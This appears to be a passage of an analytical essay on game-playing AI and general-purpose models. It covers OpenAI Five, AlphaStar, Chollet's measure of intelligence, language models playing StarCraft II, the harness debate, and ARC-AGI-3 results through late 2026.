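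AlphaStar's training differed more, but DeepMind built its network largely from parts common in language research. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, processed the list of units. An LSTM, an older kind of network with a memory, tracked the game over time. An LSTM also holds 84% of the adjustable values in OpenAI Five's network.

OpenAI's conjecture has held up rather well for two-sided games. Tencent's agent for Honor of Kings and the later agents for Stratego and Generals.io all learned through some form of self-play. It is more doubtful that any of them "solved" its game, since KataGo was far stronger than any human at Go and still kept losing to the same trick.

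### What each project needed besides

Parts of the recipe also could not be reused. OpenAI's staff wrote OpenAI Five's reward at the start of the project from their own knowledge of Dota, and Berner and colleagues say its extra signals were important for successful training. The staff tried other algorithms early on and chose PPO because it was the first to show progress. They also set many details for historical reasons or after preliminary tests, since full ablations would have cost too much.

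AlphaStar needed human replays, and the robot hand needed a carefully tuned simulator. Specialists took months to work out what each project needed besides reinforcement learning, so some of the generality that people credited to the method came from the engineers.

Each task also took thousands of years of simulated practice, which is why the conjecture includes the condition about simulation. Most useful work has no opposing team, agreed score or accurate simulator. The robot hand already fell outside the conjecture because it had no opponent and its simulator only approximated the real hand.

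### Chollet's argument about bought skill

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, gave the best-known argument against inferring intelligence from game results in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that skill at a task depends heavily on what the designers build in and how much training data they supply. With unlimited data, they can produce almost any level of skill, so the result is weak evidence of the system's ability to cope with anything new. He instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of the tasks.

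OpenAI Five offers a test of this argument because Valve kept changing Dota. OpenAI moved the agent to a new version of the game eight days before the match against OG. The agent had played 45,000 years of Dota in 180 days of actual training, an average of 250 years a day, so it could have played about 2,000 years of the new version before the match. A professional practising 12 hours a day would have had 96 hours in those eight days. The agent therefore had, roughly, up to 180,000 times as much practice with the new version. It beat OG, but under Chollet's definition its win is little evidence of intelligence unless one also considers how much that practice contributed.

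The same episode also counts a little in the agent's favour. It adjusted in eight days, while a fresh agent, Rerun, needed two months to reach the top level, so most of what the existing agent had learned must have survived the change. OpenAI's engineers made this possible with a technique they called surgery, which alters a network's inputs or shape without losing its skill. They used it more than 20 times in ten months.

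Human practice is hard to count, though. OG's players came to Dota with decades of experience of moving objects, rivals and other games, and brains evolved to handle such things. Chollet's definition allows for prior knowledge, but nobody knows how to convert it into hours of Dota. Learning efficiency also doesn't matter for every purpose. A company that wants a program to control a power grid will hardly care if it took 10,000 simulated years to train.

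Chollet's argument is right about AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, whose designers used vast amounts of training to produce skill at one game. But it doesn't show that a system with that much training must be narrow. If enough data can produce skill at one task, training on enough different tasks might produce the ability to learn new ones quickly, though in 2019 this was only a possibility.

### Korzekwa's dilemma

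Korzekwa ended the 2019 study without deciding whether AlphaStar's success meant that AI can plan far ahead or that StarCraft needs less planning than people thought.

The dilemma seems to depend on the assumption that any planning has to happen during the game. A chess player who has memorised an opening can play 15 excellent moves without thinking, because other people did the analysis years earlier. Self-play can likewise give an agent habits that serve as a plan in familiar situations.

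If this is right, whether StarCraft requires planning depends on how much the player has practised. An agent with 200 years of play may not need to think ahead as a newcomer does. To find out whether a system can plan, researchers should give it a game it has never played and only a few attempts. This would also roughly measure Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency.

Korzekwa was pessimistic about such comparisons. He wrote that if AlphaStar was hard to compare with people even with every command recorded, AI systems that drive or write novels would be harder still. He suggested worrying less about direct comparisons and watching the general trend.

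### General-purpose models at StarCraft II

Researchers can now test general agents on StarCraft II directly, because a large language model can read a written description of the game and reply with a command. Most of these tests use the game's built-in opponents, which *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy* (2025) lists in ten levels. The top three levels cheat, so the strongest opponent that plays by the normal rules is level 7, called Elite. DeepMind put Elite at about the level of a middling human player.

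In 2025, language models needed a good deal of help to play StarCraft II. *Orak* (2025), a benchmark built from video games, paused the game whenever a model was thinking. Under those conditions, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each won all four of their matches against a built-in opponent, while a very small model, Llama-3.2-3B, won none. *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) reports that a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, won 55% of its games against level 6. After further training on the game, which made it partly a specialist, it won 71% against level 6 and 73% against level 7.

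*JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used no such training and kept the game running while the models generated their responses. A fast, cheap model called JEV chose at most one command a second from a list of legal ones. GPT-6 Astra, the more capable model, set the goals and revised them about once a minute.

| Controller | Opponent | Result | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV alone | Level 2 | No result | 20:00 (time limit) |
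| JEV and GPT-6 | Level 5 | Win | 13:28 |
| JEV and GPT-6 | Level 6 | Win | 10:49 |
| JEV and GPT-6 | Level 7 | Win | 12:48 |
| JEV and GPT-6 | Level 7 | Win | 15:55 |
| JEV and GPT-6 | Level 8 (sees more than the rules allow) | Loss | 10:14 |

Two wins are too few to estimate a win rate, as Ma and colleagues say, and every game was Protoss against Zerg on one map. Still, a pair of models that had not been trained specifically for StarCraft beat the strongest opponent that doesn't cheat, for about $3.71 a game.

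The system's four wins did not depend on fast clicking. It made 2,871 decisions in 53 minutes of play, and 1,955 of them were decisions to wait, which leaves about 17 commands a minute. One command can turn into several orders, so this figure isn't comparable with a player's actions per minute, but the style of play is clearly different from AlphaStar's.

The system was weak at controlling individual units in battle, which AlphaStar did best. Ma and colleagues also ran 105 small battles in which JEV chose each unit's action. The game paused after every step until all the choices were in, so slow thinking was not a disadvantage, but the system won only seven battles and killed about 38% of the enemy units on average.

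JEV alone never built a second base, even against level 2. Ma and colleagues explain that a program that bases its choices only on what it can build now may keep using up its minerals and never save enough to expand. With GPT-6 setting aside minerals, the system expanded within the first three minutes of every game it won. This suggests, in answer to Korzekwa's dilemma, that StarCraft does reward planning for a player without practice, and that a general-purpose model can supply some of it. The evidence is suggestive at best, because Ma and colleagues also improved the menu of commands and how the game carried them out between the two versions.

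General-purpose models play a full game of StarCraft II about as well as an average human, or somewhat better, while AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of ranked players in October 2019. But GPT-6 Astra can also write software and solve puzzles it has never seen, which AlphaStar could not.

### Harnesses

*JEV-Star* relied heavily on hand-written code, which chose where buildings went, turned each command into detailed orders, and hid purchases that would have reduced the savings for a new base. *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* criticises an earlier system, TextStarCraft II, for a similar reliance on scripts, which carried out the model's decisions and so simplified the game.

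Developers call the software around a model a harness. It determines what the model sees, which tools it can use and what it remembers between moves. The argument about harnesses became widely known in 2025 through Pokémon, a series of role-playing games in which players explore, solve puzzles and train creatures to fight. Developers streamed Claude, Gemini and other models playing the old Game Boy versions, each with a different harness. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue* with a harness that included a text map of the squares the character could walk on, and that passed long routes and boulder puzzles to separate copies of Gemini with their own instructions. Viewers disagreed about whether Gemini had beaten the game.

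The dispute over the harness repeats the one about the Rubik's cube solver, though a harness may help in quite different ways. Kociemba's algorithm gave the robot hand a solution that its network did not work out itself. A text map gives the model some of the information it would otherwise have to get from images, much as sensors inside the cube did for the hand. When a second copy of Gemini solves a boulder puzzle, Gemini is still doing the solving, but a person had to notice that boulder puzzles needed special attention.

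OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten *Pokémon FireRed* and solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-open mathematics problem. That is a far wider range than any 2019 system had. The same model scored 7.8% on a set of small puzzle games that people can solve in minutes.

### ARC-AGI-3, a test that counts moves

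These puzzle games make up ARC-AGI-3, the third in a series of tests that began with Chollet's 2019 paper. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released it in March 2026 and describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and has at most five keys, an undo button and a click. No one explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to work out both by trying things. Each game has several levels, and later ones combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

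The design avoids several of the complaints made in 2019. Each game changes only when the player acts, so fast reactions don't help, and the controls are too simple for precision to matter much. ARC Prize keeps 110 of the 135 games off the internet so that models can't practise them. It also requires each game to differ from the others in the series and from existing video games.

The scoring comes closest to Chollet's idea. Ten members of the public try each game, and a game counts as fair if at least two of them finish it without help. For each level, ARC Prize takes the number of actions of a good but not exceptional player, such as the third best of five who finished. If that player used h actions and the model used a, the model's score for the level is

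S = (h/a)²,

up to a cap slightly above the human mark. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels carry more weight, and ARC Prize stops a model that has used five times the human number. A system that learned by trying everything, as reinforcement learning does early in training, would score almost nothing.

The score counts only actions in the game. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that a model can think for any length of time and run code on its own computer without penalty. A model can therefore write a small simulation of the game and try out plans inside it. This resembles OpenAI Five's simulated practice, except that OpenAI Five could practise in the real game, while here the model has to work out the rules before it can simulate anything.

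ARC Prize at first allowed no harnesses on its official leaderboard because it wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not the engineers', a concern that also dates back to 2019. It had paid researchers to build harnesses while looking at three games, then tested them on others. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. This is the clearest demonstration so far that a harness can contain the solution. In March 2026, the best model scored 0.5% without a harness, while humans could solve every game.

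### From 0.5% to 100% in nine months

Better harnesses followed within months. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, check it against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. With this harness, unmodified Claude models scored about 99% on the 25 public games. The team used a stronger model to rerun games that scored below 80 and kept the better result, which raised the average a little. NVIDIA (2026) then reported that its agent system had raised Claude Opus 5's score on the benchmark from 30% to 100%.

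ARC Prize does not count results on the public games, because engineers can study them. To demonstrate the problem, it published a program that scores 100% on all of them by replaying human moves. Harnesses that worked on games their builders hadn't seen would be better evidence of general competence. In *Continual Harness*, Karten tried to remove the need for a human builder by letting the system improve its own harness during play. In two earlier games, the system progressed about as efficiently as it did with a hand-crafted harness.

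In July, OpenAI made a different complaint, that the official set-up was handicapping its model. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's post, the official software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past actions and some short notes but had to work the game out afresh each time. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise long conversations instead. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote only a sixth as much.

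ARC Prize changed its policy and now reports two results, each labeled. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own system for preserving private reasoning and condensing long conversations. According to ARC Prize's published rules, neither gives models extra tools such as code execution or web search by default.

The table shows scores on games that ARC Prize keeps private, though model companies' servers receive the games during testing. The December figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

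| Date (2026) | Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize observed that it turned an unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and used its own shorthand to track the state and plan moves. A general-purpose model whose reasoning is preserved therefore now learns these games at least as efficiently as people do, measured in moves.

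### Whether the harness or the model earned the score

Astra's 99.9% score started a familiar argument. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) points out that many outlets, including Constantin's own, compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is under the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%. Constantin also found that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best Standard score at maximum reasoning effort.

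The criticism of the comparison is right, but the headline goes too far. Preserving a model's own reasoning gives it nothing it didn't produce, and nobody calls it an aid when human players remember their thoughts between moves. The harness and the model both matter. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same two improvements in July and it scored 38.3% on the public games, while GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the private ones about five weeks later. The games were different, but the gap is too large for that alone to explain it. The Standard score also rose eightfold over the same period without those improvements. The cube hand's results followed a similar pattern, with networks of very different ability using the same solver.

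A more serious doubt is whether developers raised the scores by training heavily on similar puzzles, which Chollet calls buying skill. ARC Prize believes this happened with its first two tests. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the results, until the private puzzles closely resemble ones it has trained on. As evidence, ARC Prize cites Google's Gemini 3, which used the tests' usual code for colours in its reasoning although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test. Developers could have done the same with small puzzle games after March 2026, even though the test's own games were private. No published evidence shows that OpenAI did. The jump from 7.8% to 62.7% in under two months could have come from such training or from an improvement in general ability.

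The score also leaves out cost. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 a game if the run covered the 55 games in that private set. ARC Prize designs its games so that a person can finish one in about 20 minutes. The run with the Standard harness scored lower and cost more, at $26,098. Costs have usually fallen quickly.

ARC Prize doesn't claim that the result is artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games in its test are short, wait for the player, and have no human opponent searching for the model's weaknesses. StarCraft II games are long, run in real time, and can involve such opponents. The same model, with help from code, lost at level 8 in StarCraft II.

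Faisal reports that ARC Prize is already preparing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027. Its tasks will require players to come up with new ideas, because current models have become so good at applying known ones.
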